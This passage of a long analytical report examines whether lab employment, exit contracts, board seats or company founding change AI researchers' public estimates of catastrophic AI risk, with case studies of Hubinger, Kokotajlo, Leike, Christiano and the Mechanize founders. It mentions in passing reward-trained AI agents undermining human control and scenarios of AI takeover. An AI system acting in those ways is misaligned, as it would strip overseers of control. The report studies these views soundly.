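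Hubinger's estimate is at least as alarming as Hinton's considered figure. A 10–20% chance of extinction, spread evenly over 30 years, is about 3.5–7% per decade, while Hubinger's minimum is 10%. The two estimates were made nearly two years apart, and neither man necessarily thinks the risk is spread evenly. Still, Hubinger, who was working at a frontier lab, gave a higher figure for the near future than Hinton, the most famous person to have left one.

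Hubinger's statement shows that lab employees can say such things under their own names. Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI also gave an estimate, putting the risk at 70% without intervention. Because that estimate is conditional, it isn't comparable with Hubinger's. A few outspoken employees also can't show how many others hold back. If 100 people at a lab thought the risk was above 10% and three said so, the other 97 might be keeping quiet because of their jobs, or they might just not care to post about it.

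It is also easy to voice alarm at Anthropic, which has warned about AI for years. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Hubinger therefore risked less than he would have at a company whose chief executive dismisses the danger. It seems strained to treat his alarm as advertising and say that his post both promoted the product and defended his employer, because a firm about to sell shares gains little when a research lead announces that it has no plan for its central technical problem.

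Hubinger was also answering a post that tens of millions of people were reading, and it is much easier to confirm a colleague's warning than to issue the first one. If Coxon's resignation prompted Hubinger to speak, he is a poor comparison for Coxon. The problem is worse because, according to The National, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned only the day before that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI.

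Even sorting people into those who stayed and those who left takes care. Lichtenberg lists Joe Benton among the Anthropic safety researchers who backed Coxon. According to Hindustan Times, Benton had left Anthropic for METR in late August, so a study that relied on Lichtenberg's article would count him as having stayed.

Hubinger worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic. A dated estimate from his time at MIRI, for the same outcome over the same ten years, would help show whether joining Anthropic changed what he says. Without one, his statement shows that Anthropic employs someone who will publicly put the risk above 10%, but he might have said 10% or 60% if he had never worked there.

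## OpenAI's departures in 2024 and the contracts that limited criticism

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused. Hundreds of people may have signed. Any comparison of what former employees said before and after leaving OpenAI therefore relies on statements from a few of them, and the contracts explain some of the others' silence.

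### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. When employees left, the company sent them a "general release", which is usually just a promise not to sue. Excerpts in the 2024 forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* show that OpenAI's version also required departing employees never to disparage the company to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation." They also had to keep the terms secret forever, so they could not explain their silence. Anyone who broke either promise was liable for OpenAI's damages, with no upper limit.

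Equity gave departing employees a strong reason to sign the exit contracts. *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* (Davies, 2024) reports that those who refused could lose all their vested equity, which Vox thought was probably worth millions of dollars. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* recounts that, in cases that Vox's Kelsey Piper examined, employees had seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer.

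Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published papers from April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it sweeping powers over that equity. Business Insider notes that Altman had signed them, though he may not have read them closely. The threat could discourage criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out. For example, someone with $2 million in vested equity who sees a 5% chance of losing it over a critical blog post faces an expected loss of $100,000.

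Not everyone who signed felt bound. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, commented on the forum post that some people may never have noticed the clause, and that OpenAI would have looked extremely bad if it had enforced it. Another signer, who went on to work at METR, had assumed that factual criticism was still allowed and couldn't recall the risk of financial penalties ever affecting a decision. They thought signing probably had some effect anyway, because they wanted a reputation for keeping their agreements. The contract's effect could therefore vary from one signer to another, and an outsider couldn't tell whether it was the reason a former employee hadn't criticised OpenAI.

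### The releases at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 23 May 2024, less than a week after Piper's first report, OpenAI told its former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* quotes an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the departing employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered a majority of past employees.

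Few former employees announced that OpenAI had released them from these agreements. The forum post gave a count of more than 500 people who might have signed and only five who had publicly reported being free. One former employee said that after the release email they still couldn't admit that the agreement had existed, and had to ask OpenAI's human resources department for permission to mention it. Piper, replying to the post, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all told her later that they were free, and she thought most people would not want to make a public statement anyway. Her evidence is better than the count of announcements, which mostly measures how willing people are to attract attention.

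Anthropic had used similar agreements, though with less money at stake. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda confirmed that he had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He received cash for signing and had no equity to lose. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them that June.

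McCandlish said that everyone was now free to disclose having signed. This did not by itself free them to criticise, and Anthropic said it would continue to honour mutual agreements. Nanda asked for and got a release from both the secrecy and the non-disparagement terms.

### What restrains leavers in 2026

Confidentiality agreements remain, and they may always have mattered more than the non-disparagement clauses. The signer who went to METR thought so, because criticism based on anything seen inside a lab would already break a confidentiality agreement. A non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism rests on public information. The same person said informal pressure was also a strong influence, since a lab can stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

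OpenAI's promise about vested equity also did not guarantee that former employees could sell their shares. Staff at a private company usually sell their shares in company-arranged sales called tender offers, and if the company excludes a former employee, they may have no way to sell. In a 2024 letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to punish critics by excluding them from these sales. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not address the request.

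Confidentiality rules can also affect current employees, as a dispute in autumn 2026 shows. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, but did not say what the alleged breach of trust was.

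All three had spoken publicly while working at OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Balesni as putting the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. It also quotes Korbak as writing that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated a good deal of criticism for a time, but the three warned in an open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak."

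If the people who stayed understated their concerns out of caution, they are a worse comparison group. Suppose a leaver's stated risk remains at 20%, while the colleagues who stayed lower theirs from 20% to 15%. The difference-in-differences estimate is +5 points, so leaving appears to have made the researcher more alarmed, although only the colleagues changed what they said.

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but much of what AI researchers fear is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

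A California law in force since 1 January 2026 addresses part of the problem. It bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks, and it lets those employees sue (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Once an employee has shown a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions (Mondaq, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed the group the law protects. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify.

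The California law also protects reports to the authorities or within the company, but not posts on X. It may make it safer to raise a concern while working at a lab, but it will lead to few of the public statements needed for a before-and-after comparison.

Connecticut has also passed whistleblower protections (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). A federal bill would go further than California's law by covering former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger as well as breaches of federal law. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, has pursued the matter since at least August 2024, when he asked OpenAI for copies of its revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He tried to fast-track the bill in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal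 AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Kokotajlo, Leike and Sutskever

Three people who left OpenAI within about a month of each other in 2024 handled their departures differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign the exit agreement. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike criticised the company within days of resigning, while Sutskever gave no reason for leaving.

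| | Before leaving | At departure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | About 65% in 2021, before joining OpenAI | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly | 70% in June 2024, 70–80% in 2025 |
| Leike | 10–90% in 2023 | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | Joined Anthropic the same month |
| Sutskever | Co-wrote in 2023 that superintelligence could cause extinction | No reason given | Founded an AI company in June 2024 |

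Kokotajlo gave his 65% estimate in a review of Carlsmith's 2021 report, answering the same six-step question that Carlsmith had answered with 5%. After leaving OpenAI, he told The New York Times there was a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, which is a wider outcome with no deadline. The change of question could explain all of the 5-point rise (0.23 in log-odds). Even the top of his 2025 range, 80%, is only 15 points (0.77) above his 2021 figure.

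Kokotajlo was very pessimistic about AI before OpenAI started paying him and after it stopped. A dated estimate of overall risk from his two years at the company is harder to find. Without one, nobody can rule out that his stated estimate fell while he worked there and rose again when he left, as we would expect if lab pay leads researchers to state lower risks.

His opinion of OpenAI seems to have changed far more. Davies quotes him as having quit after "losing confidence that [the company] would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and Engadget's *Sam Altman is ‘embarrassed’ that OpenAI threatened to revoke equity* (2024) quotes his estimate that this was about 85% of his family's net worth. The company later backed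 down, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so it is hard to see his warning as a bid for money. His willingness to risk so much also makes him a poor guide to what the average departing employee thinks.

Leike's risk estimate of 10–90% is even less useful than Carlsmith's "double-digit", but his criticism of OpenAI is much more definite. He resigned without explanation, then wrote that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He posted this six days before OpenAI released former staff from their agreements not to criticize it, so presumably he had not signed one or was prepared to break it.

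He announced his job at Anthropic eleven days after the post. His move between two frontier labs is a poor test of the claim about lab pay, because a lab was paying him before and after. If money influenced him, the effect should appear in how he judged each company. His criticism of OpenAI fits a future employee of its rival, but it fits equally well with someone who had just watched his team struggle for resources. Checking whether he judged both labs by the same standard, before and after the move, would help separate these explanations.

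Sutskever's departure shows that a researcher with serious complaints may leave without voicing them publicly. In his farewell in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is safe and beneficial. His deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI became public in 2025. In it, he confirmed that in late 2023 he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Piper says that Sutskever's non-disparagement agreement was mutual, so the general release did not cover it. The agreement may have kept him quiet, but he may also have had other reasons, since he had publicly regretted his part in the board's attempt to remove Altman.

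### Criticism of a company and estimates of risk

OpenAI's non-disparagement clause covered statements about OpenAI. On a plain reading, a former employee would have disparaged the company by saying that it neglected safety, but not by saying that AI had a 70% chance of destroying humanity. The clause could therefore suppress criticism of the company without affecting the P(doom) estimates that former employees gave.

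An investigator who combines risk estimates and statements about a lab into one alarm score will get misleading results. For example, a hypothetical researcher might put the risk at 30% throughout. While employed, she gives that estimate and says nothing about her lab. After leaving without signing a contract that limits criticism, she gives the same estimate and adds that the lab cut corners. Her alarm score rises, although her risk estimate hasn't changed. If she had signed, her score would have stayed flat, and the investigator might have concluded that leaving had no effect on her opinion of the lab.

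Someone who raises their estimate of AI risk from 20% to 40% because of something they saw at work will have to explain the increase, and the explanation may be confidential or disparaging, so some people will prefer not to give a new number at all. This effect is indirect, and it should be weakest for people who, like Kokotajlo, had published their estimates and reasons before taking the job.

### Ten leavers, three of whom speak

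If a former employee has made no statement, an investigator may drop that person from the study or assume that their view hasn't changed. Either choice can lead to the wrong answer, because silence isn't a neutral observation.

Suppose ten researchers leave a lab, and leaving changes their private risk estimates by these amounts, in percentage points:

+20, +15, +10, +5, 0, 0, 0, 0, −5, −5

Suppose ten researchers leave, and their views on AI risk have changed by an average of 4 points. Three of them have the most to say, so they turn down the exit agreement and speak publicly. The other seven sign and say nothing. The average change among the three who speak is 15 points, nearly four times the average for all ten.

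Studying more people doesn't correct the error. With 100 leavers in the same proportions, 30 would speak and their average would still be 15, but the investigator would be more confident in that wrong number.

If m is the average change among the seven silent leavers, then

average change = 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × m = 4.5 + 0.7m

Dropping the silent leavers means assuming that m is 15, while counting them as unchanged means assuming that m is 0, which gives an average of 4.5. That is close to the true average here only because I chose seven changes that nearly cancel out. If all seven had become 10 points more worried and kept quiet to protect their equity, the true average would be 11.5, but counting them as unchanged would still give 4.5.

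The bias can also make leavers seem less worried than they are. Senior staff may know the most alarming things and also have the most equity, the strictest confidentiality duties and the mutual agreements that OpenAI did not cancel. If the seven who stayed silent had become 20 points more worried on average, the true average change across all ten leavers would be 18.5 points, and the three who spoke would understate it. If we know only that each of the seven changed by between −10 and +20 points, the average for all ten could be anything from −2.5 to 18.5, so the three public warnings are compatible with leavers having become slightly less worried on average.

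Knowing who signed would narrow this range. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that former employees who were free to criticise the company should say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative. These disclosures would not fully solve the problem, because people who refused to sign differ from those who agreed. Kokotajlo and someone who signed without reading the clause would probably have behaved differently even with identical contracts.

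The release of May 2024 offers a better comparison, because OpenAI lifted the restriction from most signers at once, whatever they thought about AI. An investigator could list everyone who left before the release, count their public criticisms of OpenAI in the year before it and the year after, and compare signers with former employees who never signed. If the clause had silenced people, criticism should have risen more among the signers. Their P(doom) estimates should not have changed, because the clause didn't cover such estimates. If the estimates rose too, fear of the contract had probably kept signers from saying things it allowed.

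However, the release came during a scandal that gave both groups new reasons to criticise OpenAI. Some signers also didn't trust the release, because their original agreements allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. Any signers who stayed quiet afterwards may have had no criticism to make, or may still not have felt safe criticising the company.

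## Several moves by one person: Paul Christiano

If a lab's money changes what researchers say about AI risk, the change should reverse when they leave the lab and reappear if they go back. Paul Christiano has left OpenAI and, in a sense, returned. He led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's judgments of their output. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In 2024, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, he moved to the US government's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates frontier models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He has given numerical estimates of the danger since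 at least 2019, but they almost never measure the same thing.

### What a return adds

Take one statement from a researcher's time at a lab, one from their time away and one from after their return. Leaving aside private changes of mind, the model from the start of the report gives

y(1) = a + g(1) + b
y(2) = a + g(2)
y(3) = a + g(3) + b

If shared news raises everyone's estimates at a steady rate, and the statements are evenly spaced, then

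b = [y(1) + y(3)]/2 − y(2)

For example, suppose a researcher estimates the risk at 10% while at the lab, 21% after leaving and 20% after returning. Someone who saw only the departure would think that being at the lab lowered the estimate by 11 points, while someone who saw only the return would think it was 1 point. News was adding 5 points per period, so the formula gives b = −6, meaning that being at the lab lowered the estimate by 6 points.

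A negative b fits the claim that lab pay rewards reassurance, and a positive b fits the claim that alarm advertises the product. The test needs no comparison group as long as the news is steady. If most of the bad news comes between the second statement and the third, b will be too high, and the lab will seem to make people more alarmed than it does. The estimate will also be too high if researchers return to the lab because they have become more worried.

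### Christiano's estimates

| Date | Position | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | OpenAI | 10% | Expected loss of the future's value because people fail to align AI | None | None (over 10% if AI comes soon) |
| December 2021 | ARC | 10–20% | The same | None | None (near 100% if alignment fails completely) |
| April 2023 | ARC | 15% | AI systems that humans build take over | Until AI makes human thinking work basically obsolete | Allows for efforts at prevention |
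| April 2023 | ARC | 22% | Any AI takeover, including by AI that other AI builds | None stated | The same |
| April 2023 | ARC | 20% | Most humans die | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | The same |
| April 2023 | ARC | 46% | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up" its future | The same 10 years | The same |
| 9 September 2026 | CAISI, joining the OpenAI Foundation board | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year and three years | "All-things-considered" |

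The 2019 figure comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview he gave while on OpenAI's safety team. He called the 10% figure made up, but was more confident that the true figure was below 50%. The 2021 figure comes from an interview with Filan (2021).

Christiano published the four 2023 figures in a post, partly because people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast that month. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying on the podcast that the chance of doom was perhaps "50-50" soon after AI systems reach human level. The Independent's headline, *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, left out the part about human-level systems. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported that he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% on the same podcast.

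Christiano doesn't seem to have published an estimate between joining the government and joining the board. An estimate from early 2026 would have been an unusually good baseline, because a government salary depends on neither donors nor a lab.

### The one pair that matches

In both the 2019 and 2021 interviews, Christiano estimated how much of the future's expected value humanity loses by failing to build AI that tries to do what people want. Both times he excluded other dangers from AI, gave no deadline and allowed for the chance that alignment succeeds. He left OpenAI between the two interviews.

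His estimate went from 10% to a range of 10–20%, a change of 0 to 10 percentage points (0 to 0.81 in log-odds). The claim about lab pay predicts a rise when he left the lab. But the claim about philanthropic money also predicts a rise if the move brought him closer to donors, and by 2021 he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

The change is also no bigger than the usual variation in his answers. He told AI Impacts that they would get different numbers if they asked again, and that his answers varied more from day to day than his views really changed. In 2023 he wrote that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. In log-odds, 66% and 33% are each about 0.7 away from 50%, nearly as much as the largest possible change between 2019 and 2021. A researcher could reduce this noise by asking him the same question on several days and averaging the answers, but he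 admits that he sometimes anchors on figures he has given before. Anchoring would also hide a real effect of changing jobs.

### How mismatched figures create an effect

Someone relying on headlines might list Christiano's risk estimate as 10% at OpenAI in 2019, 50% at ARC in 2023 and 15% on joining OpenAI's board. The estimate seems to jump when he leaves OpenAI and drop when he returns, as a critic of lab money would expect. The formula gives b = −37.5 points (ignoring the uneven spacing of the dates).

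This result depends almost entirely on which 2023 figure goes in the middle. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces the whole list from his post, including the parts of each total, and any of these figures could pass for his P(doom):

| 2023 figure | Change since 2019 (10%) | Change to 2026 (15%) | Apparent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future irreversibly messed up, 46% | +36 | −31 | −33.5 |
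| Any AI takeover, 22% | +12 | −7 | −9.5 |
| Takeover by AI that humans build, 15% | +5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Most humans die because of a takeover, 11% | +1 | +4 | +1.5 |

Christiano held all four opinions on the same day in the same job. Depending on which one is used, the apparent effect of working for OpenAI still ranges from a large reduction in his stated estimate of the risk to a small increase.

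The 46% is much higher than the others because more than half of it involves no takeover. It consists of 22% for takeover, 9% for most humans dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes made while technology is changing fast, such as creating a lasting dystopia. The 20% for most humans dying includes the same 9%, plus 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover. Christiano thinks many people might survive a takeover, and by "most humans" he meant more than half, so the 20% is not an estimate of extinction.

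An expected loss can't go in the same series as a probability without a further assumption about how bad the outcome would be:

expected loss = probability of takeover × share of the future's value lost in a takeover

The 2019 figure is best compared with the 15% for AI that humans build, because in 2019 he regarded dangerous AI built by other AI as a separate problem. If a takeover destroys two thirds of the future's value, a 15% chance of one means an expected loss of 10%, which was his answer in 2019. If it destroys nearly everything, the expected loss is about 15%, in the middle of his range for 2021. He said in 2019 that even unaligned AI was probably not that bad, but in 2021 he said that a complete failure of alignment would destroy close to 100% of the future's value. His views may therefore not have changed at all between 2019 and 2023, but the figures can't establish that either.

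A risk estimate depends as much on the conditions it assumes as on the outcome it describes. When a reader asked about the 2023 post, Christiano put the chance that AI built by humans would take over at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected. His answer to an interviewer could therefore more than triple depending on whether the question specified which efforts to assume.

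### The same 15%, with a deadline

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over the next year and 15% over the next three years. A constant 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years, so he expects the danger to grow. Loss of control is close to what he called takeover in 2023, and one of his takeover estimates then was also 15%. Treating the two 15% figures as estimates of the same risk would suggest that three years of AI progress had not changed his opinion.

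But the 2023 figure covers a much longer period. Anything that happens in the next three years also counts towards the long-run risk, so his long-run estimate in 2026 could be anything from 15% to 100%. If loss of control and takeover are the same thing, his long-run estimate could have fallen from 22% to 15% or risen to 80%.

His near-term estimate almost certainly went up. He told Filan in 2021 that there was a 5–10% chance of AI doing most human work much faster within ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 1.5–3% for any three years, and he didn't think such AI would always lead to a takeover. His three-year risk at the time can therefore hardly have been above 3%, compared with 15% in September 2026. The 2021 figure is inferred from his answer to a different question, but a rise fits his remark in the statement that he "now" sees a meaningful risk in the very near term.

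Most of that increase probably comes from news about AI. Christiano is concerned that AI systems may automate AI research within several months to several years and set off very rapid growth in capabilities. He is also concerned that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which recent incidents suggest can lead agents to undermine human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes dramatic progress within a year in AI systems' autonomy, hacking ability and usefulness for AI research. So much happened between the second statement and the third that the assumption of steady news fails. This pushes b upwards and could hide a calming effect of the return to OpenAI.

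A more basic problem is that Christiano published the statement on the day OpenAI announced his appointment. It shows what he thought on arrival, before serving on the board could have affected his views much, though he may have written it with his new colleagues in mind. It belongs with the "before" figures. The move-and-return test therefore has a usable comparison for his departure but none for his return, so its result is uninformative. To complete the test, Christiano would have to answer the 2019 question again now and after a year or more on the board.

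### A board seat instead of a salary

Even a later estimate would test a different kind of interest. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would be a full member of its board and of its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He would also be a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company. Cadena 3 reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI but will recuse himself there from everything involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

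The announcement has no information about pay or shares, including whether he kept any from his first period at OpenAI. The Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its charitable work depends partly on the company's value, but the stake doesn't make its directors richer. Loyalty to the rest of the board and the wish to keep his influence over OpenAI may put more pressure on him than money does. A safety committee also has more reason to exist if the danger is serious, which could raise his estimates of the danger. OpenAI's internal evidence could change those estimates in either direction.

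Christiano's opening statement shows little sign of deference to OpenAI. He wrote that the AI industry, OpenAI included, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by results that outsiders can verify. He also said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. The headline of Raj's article, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, singles out OpenAI, so anyone scoring statements about the company from press reports would record a harsher one than Christiano made. His comments the next time OpenAI releases a model over safety objections would be a better test of his independence than his P(doom), because he will share responsibility for the decision.

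### Geoffrey Irving

Geoffrey Irving has moved between similar institutions. He was a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and now works at Resolution, an organisation that hopes to align superintelligence. In October 2026 he put his P(doom) at 50% if someone creates superintelligence, and said the figure expressed his own uncertainty. He doesn't seem to have published an earlier estimate, so his moves can't show whether his employers affected his view.

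Irving's 50% could reflect the same view of how dangerous superintelligence is as Christiano's 15%, though it is much higher. If Christiano thinks there is a 30% chance of superintelligence within three years, and that only superintelligence could cause the loss of control he fears, his 15% implies a 50% risk once it exists. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. If that means a 60% chance within three years, his risk for the period is 30%, twice Christiano's. That difference would come entirely from when they expect superintelligence to arrive.

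## Founding a company: Mechanize, xAI and Yann LeCun's start-up

Christiano could join OpenAI's board only once OpenAI wanted him there. Founders need no such invitation. They choose the date themselves, often because of something they have come to believe about AI. Someone who expects AI to do most jobs, and thinks this will be good, has an obvious reason to start a company that automates jobs, so reverse causation is always a possibility. Founding also changes at least four things at about the same time:

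- The founder's wealth now depends on the company's value. Lab employees hold equity too, but a founder usually owns a far larger share.
- The founder picks the new colleagues, who probably agree with the company's purpose.
- The audience now includes investors, customers and possible recruits.
- A founder who becomes a director has legal duties to the company, and investors can sue over misleading statements about its risks.

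A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. Founders of nonprofits could help to separate them. Christiano, for example, chose his colleagues at ARC and spoke for the organisation, as a company founder would, but owned no shares in it. Comparing the two kinds of founder would come closer to isolating the effect of equity, though people who start companies probably already differed from people who start nonprofits.

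The date of a founding is also unclear. Months can pass between the first conversation with an investor, the incorporation and the announcement, and outsiders often learn only the date of the announcement.

### Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett launched Mechanize. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures and forecasts AI progress, and Erdil and Barnett had been researchers there. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can learn to do jobs, and it aims to make full automation of the economy possible as soon as it can. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor in a response quoted by Fortune.

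That accusation assumes that the founders used to be on Elmore's side. Barnett has the fullest record of the three, and he had opposed her main demand for some time. In September 2023, while at Epoch, he published a long essay against pausing AI indefinitely. He argued that a ban would have to become stricter every year, because the price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945 and better algorithms were cutting the cost of training further. He added that any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, while people went without the wealth and medical cures that AI could bring. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thought the arguments that AI would be catastrophic were too abstract to justify such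 a state. He was undecided about a brief pause.

| Subject | Barnett in 2023 | The founders from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI suddenly takes over and kills everyone | Probability in single digits | The best-known arguments for extinction make no testable predictions |
| A long halt to AI development | Probably harmful, with a 10–50% chance that society imposes restrictions causing a delay of over ten years | Full automation is inevitable, and people can choose only whether to hasten it |
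| Benefits of AI | Delay has a large cost | Abundance, to be reached as soon as possible |

The first two entries on the right come from essays that the founders published on the company's website later in 2025. The biggest difference is in the second row, where the position changes from seeing a substantial chance of a long delay to calling the technology inevitable. Even this may not be a reversal, since a technology can be inevitable and still arrive ten years late, and Barnett had already argued that a ban would be very hard to maintain.

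Barnett's attitude to the outcome is harder to place. In May 2023 he described his most likely "tale of AI doom", in which AI takes over nearly all work within about ten years and people retire, handing real power to AI systems while keeping the official titles. A forum commenter who compared this with the founders' recent writing thought that the forecast had hardly changed but that they now felt differently about it. Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, also concluded from an interview with Besiroglu and Erdil that they were happy for AI systems to control most resources and the future. But Barnett wasn't in that interview, so it can't show that he changed his mind. In his September 2023 essay he was already much more hopeful, writing that he wouldn't be surprised if most advanced AI systems turned out more ethical than most people. He has also argued that present language models do what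 people want, and aren't merely behaving well until they are strong enough to seize power.

A change of attitude like this can greatly change a researcher's P(doom). Suppose a researcher sees a 5% chance of a violent takeover and a 40% chance that people gradually hand over control. If they regard both as doom, their P(doom) is 45%. If they come to regard the gradual handover as acceptable, that number falls to 5%, even though they still expect the same future.

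Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, is a useful comparison because he stayed at Epoch. He wrote after the launch that he had started Epoch to get better evidence on AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He also said he supported faster AI development overall. So at least one colleague moved toward the founders' views without starting a company, which makes founding the company a less likely cause of those views. The comparison is imperfect because he had talked with the founders for years and Epoch had taken money from OpenAI to build a mathematics benchmark.

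### Donors' money and the founders' forecasts

Much of Epoch's funding came from Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's former employer. Some critics accused the Mechanize founders of using that money to develop a business idea. When a forum reader asked for evidence that Open Philanthropy had funded Mechanize, the only evidence offered was that the founders had worked at Epoch. A milder complaint concerned donations that Epoch had sought in February 2023 to cover its work until September 2025. Donors worried about safety may have been paying people who no longer shared their worries, and one commenter asked whether Epoch should return unspent money if its views had changed.

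Sevilla replied that Epoch's staff held a range of views, that he had tried to be open about his own, and that people who disagreed with him still found Epoch's research useful. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by Kokotajlo's group, relies heavily on that research. The founders defended Mechanize mainly by citing the benefits they expected, such as much higher living standards. Other forum users pointed out that Barnett had never hidden his opinions from the people funding his work.

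The episode counts against the theory that philanthropic money rewards alarm. Barnett publicly opposed a policy that many worried donors favoured, at a time when Epoch depended on such donors. The money may still have made him more cautious, but it evidently didn't stop him from disagreeing.

Erdil's forecasts from before Mechanize's launch and from launch week are at least ten years apart, but they date different events, so the gap is weak evidence that becoming a founder shortened his timeline. Before the launch, he and Barnett debated when AI would transform the economy on an Epoch AI podcast. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, both questioned the habit of treating utopia and extinction as the only possible outcomes, and Erdil's median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was 2055–2060. In the launch-week interview with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had invested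 in Mechanize, Erdil estimated that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier. Rapid growth could easily come some years after AI can do all remote work.

The later dates don't look like advertising either, because a start-up that sells automation has good reason to promise it soon. But they do make the company's work easier to defend. Mowshowitz argues that automating ordinary jobs mainly provides useful services if superintelligence is far off, but brings the danger closer if it is near. He thinks the founders are badly wrong about the timing, but says starting Mechanize was an obvious choice given their beliefs.

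The founders' interview includes some forecasts that outsiders can check. According to Mowshowitz, they expected AI to book flights properly in 2025 but thought it was very far from being able to play an arbitrary newly released video game. If they kept underestimating AI progress, they would be erring in the direction that makes their work seem safer. An investigator would then have to check whether Erdil had made the same error at Epoch.

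### Elon Musk and xAI

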